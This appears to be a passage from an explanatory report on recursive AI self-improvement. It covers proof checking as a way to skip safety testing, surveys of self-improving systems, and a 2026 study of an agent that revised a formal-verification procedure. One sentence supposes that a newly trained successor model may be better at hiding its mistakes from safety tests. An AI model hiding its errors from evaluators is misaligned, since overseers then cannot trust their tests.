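Automatic checks can still be slow. Axon took 103 seconds to compile one program. At that rate, a search could compile about 840 versions a day, compared with more than 600,000 using GNU's compiler. CryptOpt avoids much of this delay by checking only the final version it selects. But a search that often produced wrong programs would have to check more of them, or it might spend days improving a program that fails the final check.

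Proofs save the most time when they replace long tests of the whole system. Suppose a developer spends 30 days testing every new version of a model for safety. If a new kernel is proven to match the old one's output bit for bit, the developer can skip those tests and install it at once. A newly trained successor still needs the full 30 days, and probably more if it is better at hiding its mistakes. Proofs can therefore speed up the speed loop, but the slower loop, in which companies train new models, would continue at about the same pace.

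How easily results can be checked also seems to determine where self-improvement happens. *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 45 recent self-improving systems and found that 69% judged their own progress by something a computer can score automatically, such as a test suite or an answer key. In a wider count of 55 improvement loops, 53 relied on tests, simulations or reproducing a known result. A proof checker is an unusually reliable test of this kind.

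But a checker doesn't identify which version will be best at finding further improvements. *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) presents a simple model of a system that selects for this ability. Each program in a large collection produces other programs at random, with its own odds of producing each one. The system switches to a new program whenever that program is expected to need fewer further steps to reach the best one. In simulations with up to about a million programs, doubling the collection added only a roughly fixed number of steps.

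That would be very fast compounding, but Wang had to calculate all the scores in advance, which took longer than examining every program in the collection. A real system doesn't have these scores. It can time a new compiler and prove it correct, but it has to use the compiler to find out whether it will lead to better ones.

### Agents that revise how they prove things

If proof is the slow step, an AI system could try to get better at proving. Jiang, Vempaty and Jagmohan tested this in *Second-Order Problem Solving for Recursive Self-Improvement in Formal Verification* (October 2026). They started with a simple procedure in which a language model writes a proof, a checker examines it, and the model gets one chance to repair the proof if it fails. A second agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, then had 24 hours to improve the procedure. It could change, for example, how the procedure looked up useful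 theorems or handled errors, but not the model's weights.

The experiments covered proofs in Lean and programs in Verus, a system for writing code together with a proof that it is correct. The agent practised on one set of problems and was scored on a separate set.

| | Lean problems solved | Verus problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original procedure | 29.4% | 14.8% |
| After 24 hours of ordinary revision | 49.4% | 33.4% |
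| After 24 hours with investigation of causes | 71.2% | 59.2% |

The gap between the last two rows comes from how the agent responds to failure. In one of the study's examples, a proof fails because the model wasn't given a theorem it needs, so the agent raises the number of theorems it looks up to 20. The next proof fails because 20 theorems are too much text for the model to take in. The agent cuts the number to 15, which loses the needed theorem again, then tries 18, which is again too much text. The fault is in the search, which ranks the needed theorem too low for any number to work.

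Jiang and colleagues added a step that looks for warning signs, such as a recurring failure or two changes that undo each other. The agent then must propose a cause and test it before editing anything, and it keeps a record of what it has learned. Without the tests, the final Verus score fell from 59.2% to 33.0%, about the same as with ordinary revision. Without the record, it fell to 36.7%.

An agent left to itself rarely tests its explanations. Jiang and colleagues found that it had done so in only 15 of 134 attempts at ordinary revision. Of the direct repairs they could evaluate, 39% lowered the success rate. A self-improving system that installed every plausible change would often make itself worse, even if a checker ensured that all its proofs were correct.

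Proving more optimisations correct could speed up the wider loop. If a system finds 100 possible optimisations and can prove 71 of them correct instead of 29, it can install more than twice as many. But these rates come from test problems that weren't optimisations of the system itself, so they might not apply here.

The study also does not show compounding. The agent that revised the procedure never used the improved procedure on itself, and GPT-5.6 Sol was no better at revising at the end of the 24 hours than at the start. In Yudkowsky's terms, this is weak self-improvement. The experiment ran for one day with one model making the revisions, and both methods had temporary setbacks. A success rate also cannot exceed 100%, so from 71.2%, even a perfect procedure could solve only 1.4 times as many of the Lean problems.
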